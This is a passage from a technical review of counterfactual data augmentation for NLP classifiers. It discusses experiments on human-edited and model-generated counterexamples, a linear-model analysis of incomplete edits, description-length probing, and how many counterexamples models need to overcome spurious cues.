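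New examples are even cheaper for film reviews, because websites already hold vast numbers of reviews with star ratings. Another ordinary review costs almost nothing, while a revision costs $0.65, so comparing training sets of equal size favors revision. It makes more sense to measure what revisions add to a large set of ordinary reviews. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, adding 1,700 revisions to 19,000 originals raised BERT's accuracy on revised reviews from 88% to 94% and left its accuracy on original reviews at 93%. But their tests on other websites used only 3,400 training reviews, so a much larger ordinary set might have closed the gap.

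### Replies to the equal-size result

MNLI may be too lenient a test of whether revision works. Crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses in much the same way as SNLI's, so the two corpora share cues such as negation in contradictions. A model that learns these cues from SNLI can use them to do better on MNLI. Revision weakens some of them, so the revised set loses a little of this advantage. Film-review cues such as "horror" are much less useful on Amazon or Yelp, which could explain part of the difference between the two tasks. Shared cues don't explain why the revised set did worse on negation, where following the cue was a mistake.

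The tasks may also differ in what share of the relevant features a single edit changes. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an edit to a review changes most of the few features that determine sentiment, while an edit to an inference example leaves more of the relevant features unchanged.

Another reply is that ordinary training makes poor use of the revisions. Huang and colleagues trained their models on each revision as a separate example, without indicating which seed it came from. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) proposes a way to use the pairing. The gradient of a model's output with respect to its input gives the direction in which a small change to the input would alter the output most. The method penalizes the model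 during training when this direction differs from the direction between a seed and its revision, so the model learns from the edit as well as from the two labels.

In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put each seed and its revisions in the same training batch. They added a contrastive loss, which pulls together a model's representations of examples with the same label and pushes apart those of examples with different labels. Comparing a seed with its own revision focuses the model on the edited words, while comparing it with unrelated examples makes the model use the rest of the text too. They trained on Kaushik and colleagues' revisions and gave the methods that didn't use revisions the same number of examples. Their method beat every alternative on three of four out-of-domain sets, for both sentiment and inference, with four different pre-trained models.

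Some of those gains were small, and the method changes the training procedure as well as the data. Qiu and colleagues also confirm that plain training on revisions can do worse than a contrastive method that uses only original reviews, as it always did on out-of-domain sentiment with T5, another pre-trained model. Revisions can therefore help with inference as well as sentiment, but simply adding them to the training data doesn't guarantee an improvement.

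## Whether more varied counterexamples widen the gain

Fan and colleagues attributed the weak results in natural language inference to edits that leave most of the relevant features unchanged. If they are right, editing examples in more ways should help a model more than making further edits of the same kind. Experiments with training sets of equal size give this some support, but few of them separate the effect of variety from other differences between the sets, and several don't compare the edited examples with an equal number of ordinary ones.

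### How an edit can hide a useful feature

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a premise about a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" makes the hypothesis a contradiction. If every editor changes the verb, each number word appears equally often with both labels, and a model may learn to ignore numbers.

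They make the argument precise with a linear model. Each example has a label *y*, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, a set of target features *x*<sub>t</sub> and a set of spurious features *x*<sub>s</sub>. Both sets follow the label, with independent noise of variance 1:

*x*<sub>t</sub> = *y*μ<sub>t</sub> + noise, *x*<sub>s</sub> = *y*μ<sub>s</sub> + noise.

The target features keep this relation to the label in new data, but the spurious features may not. Suppose that μ<sub>t</sub> and μ<sub>s</sub> both have length 1, and let *x* and μ without subscripts stand for the two parts joined together. Linear regression chooses the weights *w* that satisfy

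E[*xx*<sup>T</sup>]*w* = E[*xy*],

where E means the average over the training data. In this case E[*xx*<sup>T</sup>] = *I* + μμ<sup>T</sup>, with *I* the identity matrix, and E[*xy*] = μ. Since |μ|² = 2, the solution is

*w* = μ / (1 + |μ|²) = μ/3.

The spurious features get as much weight as the target features, because nothing in the data tells them apart.

Now suppose an editor adds a revised copy of every example. A complete edit reverses the label and shifts all the target features by −2*y*μ<sub>t</sub>, which moves them to where examples with the other label lie. The spurious features stay the same, so each of their values appears equally often with both labels in the combined data. This makes E[*x*<sub>s</sub>*y*] = 0, and the products of the spurious and target features also average zero. Regression therefore gives the spurious features no weight and gives the target features μ<sub>t</sub>/2,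 as it would if the spurious features did not exist. This is the invariant solution, whose predictions don't change when the spurious features do.

An incomplete edit shifts only some of the target features, *x*<sub>1</sub>. The rest, *x*<sub>2</sub>, stay the same when the label reverses, just as *x*<sub>s</sub> does, so regression can't distinguish *x*<sub>2</sub> from *x*<sub>s</sub> and gives both zero weight. It gives *x*<sub>1</sub> the weight μ<sub>1</sub>/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the squared length of the mean of *x*<sub>1</sub> and 1 − *m* is that of the mean of *x*<sub>2</sub>.

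Take an example with one feature of each kind and *m* = 0.25, so that the three means are 0.5, 0.87 and 1:

| Training data | Weight on edited target feature | Weight on unedited target feature | Weight on spurious feature | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| With complete edits | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| With incomplete edits | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

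The test error is the average squared difference between a model's output and that of the invariant solution, on data where the spurious features are pure noise. For the model trained only on originals, this difference is μ<sub>t</sub>·*x*<sub>t</sub>/6 − μ<sub>s</sub>·*x*<sub>s</sub>/3. The square of μ<sub>t</sub>·*x*<sub>t</sub> averages 2 and the square of μ<sub>s</sub>·*x*<sub>s</sub> averages 1, so the error is 2/36 + 1/9 = 1/6.

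With incomplete edits, the difference is μ<sub>2</sub>·*x*<sub>2</sub>/2 − *k*μ<sub>1</sub>·*x*<sub>1</sub>, where *k* = (1 − *m*)/(2(1 + *m*)). Squaring it and averaging gives

¼(1 − *m*)(2 − *m*) + *k*²*m*(1 + *m*) − *km*(1 − *m*) = (1 − *m*) / (2(1 + *m*)).

This exceeds 1/6 when *m* is below 0.5. In this example, then, edits that cover less than half of the target signal, measured by squared length, make the model worse than no edits.

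Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.767. The difference comes from one step in their appendix. The edited and unedited target features are independent given the label, but both depend on the label, so the average product of μ<sub>1</sub>·*x*<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub>·*x*<sub>2</sub> is *m*(1 − *m*). The appendix sets this average to zero in one term of the calculation but includes it in another, which gives an error of 0.45 instead of 0.30 at *m* = 0.25.

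Fan and colleagues compare the direction of a classifier's weights with that of the invariant weights, and this measure supports the lower threshold. With the same numbers, the cosine of the angle between them is 1/√2 for originals only and √*m* with incomplete edits, which are equal at *m* = 0.5. Incomplete edits can still do harm, but in fewer cases than the published threshold implies.

### Training on one kind of edit

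To look for this effect in real data, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' SNLI revisions into six kinds.

| Kind of edit | Example | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase swap | "saw the director" becomes "had just met the director" | 2,760 |
| Word swap | "swimming" becomes "running" | 1,568 |
| Insertion | "the man" becomes "the tall man" | 1,462 |
| Deletion | "the lazy person" becomes "the person" | 562 |
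| Quantity | "many children" becomes "three children" | 344 |
| Negation | "is fetching" becomes "is not fetching" | 200 |

Only the three largest groups had enough examples for training. For each, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 seed examples and 700 revisions, and compared it with RoBERTa fine-tuned on a similar number of ordinary SNLI pairs. The models' accuracy on each kind of edit, in per cent and averaged over five runs, was:

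| Training data | Word swap | Insertion | Phrase swap | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

The insertion set fits the theory best. Training on it gave the highest accuracy on insertions, but accuracy on negation was 14 points lower than with ordinary pairs. Adding a word such as "tall" often makes a hypothesis neutral, so the model may have learned to predict neutral whenever a word is added, even if that word is "not". Phrase swaps transferred better, probably because they include many of the changes in the other categories.

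Some of these losses depend on which examples went into training. Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data, and on average, training on either word swaps or phrase swaps beat training on ordinary pairs for all six kinds of edit. Only the insertion set still did worse than ordinary pairs on kinds of edit it lacked. It scored 57.8% on negation, against 66.8% for ordinary pairs, and had smaller losses on word swaps, phrase swaps and quantities. The negation test has just 80 examples, so the gap there is only about seven examples.

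The insertion set's losses disappeared when edits were a smaller part of the training data. In another experiment with 7,000 examples, of which 10% were edits of one kind, the insertion set and the ordinary set both scored 77.3% on negation. Across all kinds of edit, the insertion set scored slightly higher, at 72.9% compared with 71.4%.

The linear model can explain this. If edits make up a share *q* of the training data, the average product of the label and an unedited feature is 1 − 2*q* times its value without edits. This average is zero when *q* is one half, as in the example above, but 80% of its original size when *q* is 10%. An unedited target feature then remains useful to the model, but spurious features also keep 80% of their correlation with the label. A smaller share of edits therefore limits both the harm and the benefit.

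Training on a single kind of edit worked better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Each training set had 9,427 questions, with 683 edited questions replacing ordinary ones. Training on word swaps improved accuracy on all five kinds of edit in the test, including a rise from 69.0% to 80.8% on phrase swaps. Training on negations helped mainly with negation and insertions, and lowered accuracy by two to three points on word swaps and phrase swaps. A set with only one kind of edit can evidently transfer well if that edit takes many forms, as replacing a word does.

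### More kinds of edit at the same size

Joshi and He also tested variety directly. They kept the training set at 700 seeds and 700 revisions, started with insertions alone, and added one kind of edit at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added more kinds, and with all six it was higher than after training on ordinary SNLI pairs.

This is the most direct evidence that variety helps on text from another source, but the order in which the kinds of counterexample were added weakens it. Insertions came first, and they transferred worst of the three kinds tested separately, so replacing some of them with almost any other kind might have raised accuracy. Starting with phrase swaps, or trying several orders, would have shown whether the number of kinds matters or only which kinds are used.

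Revised pairs had an advantage over ordinary pairs only up to about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary pairs kept improving MNLI accuracy while revisions added little, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result for the full set. With BoolQ, further revisions lowered scores on questions from another dataset. Joshi and He think each new ordinary example is likely to add new target features, whereas crowdworkers keep making the same few kinds of edit. The results also varied by model, as BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with the revised set and 59.7% with ordinary pairs, but RoBERTa did better with ordinary pairs, at 73.8% to 70.0%.

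Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison and got a different result. For both sentiment and inference, models trained on revisions generally did better out of domain than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data, except for a Bi-LSTM on inference. Their training settings differed from those of Joshi and He, and neither experiment shows why the results disagree.

They also found that a RoBERTa sentiment model trained on revisions tended to get sentences with complicated structures wrong. One example was a review that calls a film predictable "but" stylish. The model was 99% confident that this review was positive when trained on ordinary reviews, but leaned slightly towards negative when trained on revisions. Minimal edits mostly change individual words, so the model may have learned to ignore sentence structure along with other features that the edits left unchanged.

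Their remedy changes only the training procedure, so it needs no further editing. One added penalty encourages the model to use features that predict the label equally well in the original and revised examples. A second makes an original and its revision similar in the parts of the model's representation that don't affect its answer. Together, the penalties produced modest gains in accuracy on MNLI, from 63.5% to 64.7% for BERT and from 71.0% to 72.7% for RoBERTa.

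### Revisions that strengthen known cues

People who edit in only a few ways can also create or strengthen cues. Joshi and He found that SNLI pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis were more likely to be labelled contradiction in the revised data than in the seeds. Models trained on the revised data relied more on negation as a cue for contradiction. On pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, they scored 49.6% on the stress test and 55.7% on MNLI, compared with 57.5% and 63.3% for models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

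In the revised data, the link between word overlap and entailment also became stronger among pairs whose premise contains more than 90% of the hypothesis's words. It is unclear whether this changed the models, because those trained on ordinary pairs and on revisions both got less than 10% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, which left little room to do worse.

### Variety in grammar, words and numbers

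Editors can vary counterexamples in many ways, but not all of them matter for a given heuristic. Rozen and colleagues varied one thing at a time and found that, for sentences with verbs like "lend", BERT needed variety in grammar much more than variety in verbs.

The pattern was reversed for comparisons of numbers. After 3,000 training examples, a mismatch in sentence complexity lowered BERT's score by at most 3.2 points, while an unfamiliar range of numbers lowered it much more. Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT learned local patterns around phrases such as "more than", which look much the same in short and long sentences. A designer therefore can't assume that varying vocabulary or grammar is enough, and may need a small test of this kind to find out what to vary. The experiment has no baseline trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, so it can't show whether varied examples help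 more than ordinary ones.

### Language models as editors

Once language models could write fluent text, researchers used them to produce edits that crowdworkers seldom make. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) dropped the requirement that edits be minimal. They took topic words such as "film" and "source material" from a sentence in a review. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on text of the opposite sentiment then wrote a new sentence that had to include those words.

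They compared training sets of equal size, apparently 8,173 sentences in each, with 2,203 counterfactuals in all but the baseline. RoBERTa's accuracy, in per cent and averaged over 30 runs, was:

| Training set | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences only | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| With automatic word removal or replacement | 77.0 | 93.2 | 90.0 |
| With automatic antonyms | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
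| With freer rewrites that keep the opening | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| With human revisions | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

The freer rewrites did better than either kind of automatic minimal edit, but they beat original sentences by only 0.1 to 1.5 points. Variety probably does not explain the gain, because the rewrites scored lower than both kinds of minimal edit on a standard measure of diversity, the proportion of two-word sequences that are distinct. The rewrites were more fluent, which may have mattered more.

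More freedom in rewriting did not always improve accuracy. When Howard and colleagues chose the rewrites least like their originals, accuracy on Twitter and Amazon was slightly lower than when they chose the most similar ones. Dropping the required topic words lowered accuracy on every test except the ordinary film reviews. Increasing the number of rewrites from 4,732 to 7,489 improved results on edited film reviews but not on Amazon. The labels were also unreliable. In a small sample of the rewrites that kept the original opening, only about half had actually changed sentiment.

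*DISCO* (2022) and other papers soon used larger language models to write the counterexamples. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) sought more varied edits by giving GPT-3, an early large language model, words to use in each one. They trained a search system to find texts that resemble a counterfactual of an example rather than a paraphrase, then gave GPT-3 the main words of those texts and a few demonstrations. Asked to contradict a statement that someone's taxes were $135, GPT-3 alone just inserted "not", but with the retrieved words it wrote that they were "probably over $135".

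The comparison between these two ways of using GPT-3 is a better test of variety than most, because the editor and the number of edits stay the same. Dixit and colleagues added about 9,500 pairs to MNLI, or 3% of its size, and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Added to MNLI | HANS | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 83.8 |
| Pairs from WaNLI | 70.9 | 84.9 |
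| GPT-3 edits without retrieved words | 64.4 | 82.7 |
| GPT-3 edits with retrieved words | 72.6 | 84.3 |

GPT-3's edits improved the model on HANS only when GPT-3 was given retrieved words, and otherwise made it worse. Without those words, GPT-3 used negation in 1,400 edits, about twice as often as with them, which may have strengthened the familiar link between negation and contradiction.

But another test shows that outside words alone are not enough. When the words came from an ordinary search for texts with similar vocabulary, accuracy on HANS fell to 60.5%, lower than with any other set. The improvement came from either the relevance of the retrieved words or the particular edits they led to, and the experiment does not separate the two.

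WaNLI comes closest to a size-matched baseline. Its pairs, new examples modelled on MNLI's and made with human supervision, did almost as well as the edits on HANS and slightly better on SNLI. Dixit and colleagues did not test an equal number of additional MNLI pairs. For film reviews, their baseline was 1,700 extra Amazon reviews, which lowered accuracy on one set of short reviews from 84.6% to 73.2%, whereas the edits raised it to 90.8%. Adding so few ordinary reviews shouldn't lower accuracy that much, so something about this baseline was probably unusual, and the edits' advantage over it is weak evidence of their value.

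About 40% of the labels were wrong in samples of 100 edits for each task. The results are surprisingly good for such noisy data, which Dixit and colleagues take as a sign of how much diversity matters. It could also mean that cleaner labels would have helped more than further variety.

Crowdworkers also edited 200 MNLI examples, and those who saw sentences retrieved by the search system changed the originals more than those who did not. No model was trained on these edits, so it is unknown whether they would have made a better augmentation set.

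*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) generates counterexamples without learning from human edits or using a very large model. It uses a trained classifier to find the words that most influenced its prediction, removes them, and has T5 fill the gaps to fit a new label. During training, T5 was penalised for restoring the original words when it was given a different label. This made the text more varied and raised the proportion of edits that changed the label from 42% to 69%. The method then discards edits if the classifier doesn't predict the new label.

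Starting from 20,000 SNLI pairs, these edits raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 63.0% to 69.7%, compared with 66.3% for human revisions, which covered only a small part of the data. Ten edits per pair raised BERT's accuracy to 72.4%. The stronger RoBERTa-large gained only about two points from one edit per pair. Wen and colleagues did not test adding an equal number of new SNLI pairs, although SNLI has more than half a million. They did test synonym replacement and back-translation, which add a paraphrase of each example and gave BERT about one point on MNLI. A new example would usually teach a model more than a paraphrase does, so these comparisons probably overstate the edits' advantage.

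### Finding the heuristics automatically

Variety can also mean covering more heuristics, instead of editing in more ways. That requires finding them first. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, ranks two-word phrases by how strongly they go with a label. For a phrase *w* and label *l*, the score is

log count(*w*, *l*) × log(*p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*)).

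In SNLI, "nobody is" appears 1,784 times, always in examples labeled contradiction, which gives it a score of 8.3. "In the" appears 33,127 times, but only 42% of its uses are in examples labeled contradiction, so its score is about 2.2. Without the first logarithm, "in the" would rank first because it is so common.

Román Jaimes took 14,631 training pairs containing the top 20 phrases for each label and had a language model edit each premise so that a different label became correct. The hypotheses stayed the same, so a phrase like "nobody is" now occurred equally often with contradiction and with another label. Two language models checked every edit, and both had to approve it.

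Further training on these pairs raised the consistency of ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, from 63.5% to 81.0%. Consistency is the percentage of cases in which the model labels both a seed and its revision correctly. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 84.1%, but only to 88.4% when each pass through the data also included an equal number of fresh ordinary pairs.

The same procedure produced the training and test edits, and the study has no outside challenge set and no baseline with the same amount of further training on ordinary data. No edit is labeled neutral, so a model could raise its consistency partly by learning to choose that label less often for edited premises. Román Jaimes therefore shows that a model can learn to handle these edits without losing much accuracy elsewhere, but not that it reasons better about other pairs.

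Word counts can't find heuristics that involve a comparison between sentences. *UNMASK* has a language model read unlabelled examples and propose patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. A pattern might test whether the hypothesis has a negation word or whether most of its words occur in the premise. The procedure keeps patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

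It then checks whether a trained classifier uses each pattern. It first tests whether the classifier still favours the pattern's usual label on counterexamples, where the pattern is present but that label is wrong. If it does, another language model edits the text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's confidence in the usual label then drops, it was relying on the pattern. People who examined 100 of the accepted edits found that 94 had kept the correct label.

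In MNLI this produced ten patterns, including three forms of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and the hypothesis's length. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, though it multiplies the odds of its label by ten. Likewise, many of the thousands of words that Gardner and colleagues describe as possible cues may need no counterexamples, because no model relies on them.

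Rediscovering the overlap and negation heuristics is only modest evidence that the method can discover unknown ones. Papers about both have been public since 2018 and 2019, and the language model that proposed the patterns may have been trained on them.

*UNMASK* also uses the patterns to rebalance or reweight the existing training data, without adding counterexamples. The best of these methods raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's by 4.1 points. The baseline was ordinary training on the same data, so extra examples can't explain the gains.

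The choice of patterns also matters on a different task, classifying the online comments in CivilComments as toxic or not. Comments are grouped by label and the identity they mention, and the scores here are accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. With one rebalancing method, BERT reached 71.8% using the proposed patterns and 68.2% using single words that had passed the same statistical checks. But with a product of experts, an unchecked list of single words reached 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for the proposed patterns. That list consisted entirely of insults, while the proposed patterns mostly concerned identity words, and suppressing those made the classifier miss more toxic comments about those identities.

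## How many counterexamples are needed

In published experiments, ten counterexamples are enough for some target features and 100,000 are too few for others. Most of this difference comes from how easily the model can detect the target feature compared with the spurious one. Some of it is only apparent, because researchers report the size of an augmentation set in ways that aren't comparable.

### What a tenth of a per cent amounts to

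Adding 405 subject-object inversions to MNLI's training data raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed overlap cases from 28% to 71%. Min and colleagues describe the inversions as about 0.1% of the training data, but nearly all MNLI pairs lack full word overlap and so give no direct evidence about whether full overlap implies entailment. McCoy and colleagues count only 2,419 pairs to which the overlap heuristic applies, and 405 inversions are a large addition to that group.

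| Inversions added | Counterexamples in total | Share of all training pairs | Share of pairs with full overlap | Accuracy on non-entailed overlap cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 261 | 0.07% | 11% | 28% |
| 101 | 362 | 0.09% | 14% | 46% |
| 405 | 666 | 0.17% | 24% | 71% |
| 1,215 | 1,476 | 0.37% | 41% | 73% |

The last three rows are slight overestimates, because some inversions change the verb's ending and others have the wrong label. The first row may overstate the evidence too. Without the 133 counterexamples that a model can fit using a negation in the premise, the share of counterexamples among overlapping pairs would start at about 6% and end at 38%.

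Even in the last row, most overlapping pairs are entailed, so a model that could detect only overlap would do best by answering "entailment" for all of them, with or without the inversions. BERT therefore can't have reached 73% just by giving overlap less weight. It must have used another feature that separates the two labels, such as grammar or word order. This means counterexamples don't have to outnumber the examples that support a heuristic, but there must be enough of them for the model to learn to use a second feature.

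The counterexamples' share of all training data could still matter. Fine-tuning reduces the average error over the whole training set, and 261 mistakes among 392,702 pairs hardly raise that average.

### Measuring extractability in bits

The number of counterexamples needed to get a model to use a second feature should depend on how hard that feature is to detect. Researchers usually check whether a model represents a feature by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the model's internal representation. But a probe's accuracy is a poor measure of difficulty, because a probe with enough training data can learn almost anything.

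Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, demonstrated this with ELMo, an early pre-trained model. They trained one probe to predict real parts of speech and another to predict tags they had randomly assigned to words. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe for the random tags was more accurate, at 96.3% against 93.7%.

They propose measuring the effort of learning as well. Suppose Alice has a list of sentences and knows which ones have a certain feature. Bob has the same sentences, in the form of the model's representations, but not the labels. The description length is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover every label. She sends the first block of labels without any help from a model. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so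 far and continue to the end. The total is

*L* = *t*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *K* − Σ<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>(labels in block *i* + 1),

where *t*<sub>1</sub> is the size of the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the correct labels. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so a coin toss costs one bit and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.

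Take 80 sentences and two features with two values each. One is whether the sentence contains "not", and the other is whether its verb agrees with its subject. With some invented but plausible probabilities, the costs are:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | "Not": probability of correct label | Bits | Agreement: probability of correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Nothing | 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
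| 11–20 | First 10 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 21–40 | First 20 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 14.7 |
| 41–80 | First 40 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| All 80 | | | 12.4 | | 40.8 |

Both probes end up fairly accurate, but agreement takes more than three times as many bits because its probe needed more data. Voita and Titov's measure also gives the right result in the ELMo case, with 173,000 bits for the real parts of speech and 302,000 for the random tags.

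Lovering and colleagues define relative extractability as the spurious feature's description length divided by the target feature's. If "not" is the spurious feature here and agreement is the target, the ratio is 12.4/40.8, or about 0.3. A ratio below 1 means the target feature is harder to extract than the spurious one.

### Number sequences

Jha and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty on an artificial task, where they could control both features exactly. Each example is a sequence of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The spurious feature is the presence of the number 2. The label depends on one of four target features, which Lovering and colleagues later reused:

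| The label is 1 when... | Shortened example | Kilobits, Jha and colleagues | Kilobits, Lovering and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 appears anywhere | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| The first two numbers match | 2 2 11 12 4 | 80 | 176 |
| The first and last numbers match | 2 4 11 12 2 | 120 | 398 |
| Any two neighbours match | 11 12 2 2 4 | 250 | 242 |

Both papers measure description length on 200,000 examples. In both, the first feature is by far the easiest, but the two hardest features rank in opposite order, so the measure can't reliably separate features of similar difficulty. Three of the figures are higher than the 200 kilobits needed to send every label uncompressed. Lovering and colleagues attribute their high figures to classifiers that overfitted the small early blocks and then made confident mistakes.

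Jha and colleagues began with 200,000 training examples, half with both features and half with neither. They then added spurious-only and target-only examples, using ten amounts of each, from 0 to 100,000, in every combination. They trained about three models per combination for each of the four target features, for a total of 1,191 small networks without pre-training. The test sequences used numbers that never appeared in training, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising particular pairs.

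With the easiest target feature, ten spurious-only examples among 100,000 with both features were enough for the model to base its answers on the target feature. Even 100,000 spurious-only examples were not enough when the target feature was matching neighbours. In that case, the model mostly stopped relying on the number 2, but the target feature influenced its answers much less than it should have, except in some runs with very many target-only examples.

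As Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 target-only examples (1% of the original data), accuracy improved on examples with the target feature but stayed level or fell on those without it. They interpret this as the model moving from one rule based on the spurious feature to another. It first answers 1 when the sequence contains a 2 and 0 otherwise, then begins to answer 1 when there is no 2 as well. Above roughly 2,000 examples, accuracy rose on all four kinds of example together, which no rule based on the number 2 alone could achieve. Spurious-only examples produced a similar but noisier pattern.

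With 2,000 target-only examples and 100,000 with neither feature, the second rule, answering 1 whenever there is no 2, would be wrong for 98% of those training examples. The model more likely learned something that fitted the training data but gave wrong answers on new numbers. Jha and colleagues suggest something similar for sets with about 1% target-only examples, where adding spurious-only examples sometimes lowered accuracy. They think the model may have used particular pairs of numbers. The 1% figure is only a rough guide, because each curve averages over every amount of the other kind of counterexample.

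Jha and colleagues tell the two phases apart by comparing how often the model answers 1 when both features are present with how often it does so when only the spurious one is. If the model only trades one kind of error for another, the gap between these rates stays the same. The same calculation on Min and colleagues' results gives a gap of 24 percentage points for BERT without inversions, 39 with 101, 48 with 405 and 50 with 1,215. BERT thus became better at telling entailed from non-entailed overlap cases even with the smallest set, and there is no sign of an initial phase in which it only traded errors. Pre-training is the obvious explanation, since Jha and colleagues trained their networks from scratch.

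For matching neighbours, when the training data had ten target-only examples or none, no number of spurious-only examples improved accuracy on target-only test cases. The reverse was also true. Training data with so few target-only examples give the model no reason to answer 1 when the spurious feature is absent. This limit doesn't affect the overlap heuristic in MNLI, where crowdworkers wrote over 128,000 entailed pairs without full overlap. It could affect a narrow dataset in which every positive example has the same surface feature, where adding more spurious-only examples wouldn't help.

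Jha and colleagues say they can't tell whether the shift at 2,000 counterexamples depends on their number or their percentage of the training data, because they always started from 200,000 examples.

### The threshold for twenty pairs of features

Lovering and colleagues then asked whether extractability predicts how many counterexamples pre-trained models need. Their models judged whether English sentences were grammatical. In one task, the target feature is whether a word like "ever" stands where the grammar permits it, and the spurious feature is the presence of "no" or "not". "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both features. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is a counterexample because it has the negation but is ungrammatical. Other tasks involved subject-verb agreement or sentences with a missing object, and other spurious features included sentence length and tense,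 making 20 combinations in all.

For each one, they began with 2,000 examples, half with both features and half with neither, and set the share of spurious-only examples in the training data to 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. The threshold is the lowest share at which the model's F-score on the test set exceeds 0.99, which means almost no errors of either kind. They calculated the rank correlation between this threshold and the features' description lengths. A correlation of −1 would mean the threshold always falls as the measure in that column rises.

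| Model | Relative extractability | Description length of target feature | Description length of spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | 0.36 | −0.49 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.45 |

The easier the target feature is relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples a model needs. When the target feature was the easier of the two, models used it without any counterexamples. BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 all passed the threshold for every pair of features by the time counterexamples made up half of the data.

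For RoBERTa, the difficulty of the spurious feature alone predicts the threshold about as well as the ratio does. The choice of features probably explains this, since BERT's description lengths range only from 93 to 443 bits for the target features but vary far more for the spurious ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models readily stop using a heuristic that is hard to detect than that they readily start using a target feature that is easy to detect.

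The correlation is also less surprising than it first appears. Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by fine-tuning the whole model, not by training a probe on a fixed representation. For the target feature, they measured how quickly the model learned to tell spurious-only examples from those with both features, which is much the same task as in the main experiment. The test takes little compute, so someone planning an augmentation set could run it first to estimate roughly whether they will need dozens of examples or hundreds. But the correlation doesn't show that making a feature more extractable would reduce the number of counterexamples needed. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established causation, and suggest testing it by first training the model on another task that changes a feature's extractability.

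Their percentages also need converting before anyone applies them to a dataset like MNLI. Because the examples that aren't counterexamples divide evenly between those with both features and those with neither, a share *p* of all the data is a share 2*p*/(1 + *p*) of the examples with the spurious feature:

| Share of all examples | Number in a set of 2,000 | Share of examples with the spurious feature |
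|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 20 | 2% |
| 5% | 100 | 10% |
| 10% | 200 | 18% |
| 20% | 400 | 33% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 67% |

A threshold from this experiment could mean three quite different things for MNLI, depending on how counterexamples are measured. Unaugmented MNLI has 261 counterexamples, which would put it between the 10% and 20% rows by number. They make up 11% of its overlapping pairs, which would put it between the 5% and 10% rows, but only 0.07% of all its examples, which would put it below the first row.

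### More pre-training, fewer counterexamples

If pre-training makes target features easier to use, models with more pre-training should need fewer counterexamples. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this by pre-training RoBERTa models from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words, with three models for each amount. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pre-trained on 30 billion words.

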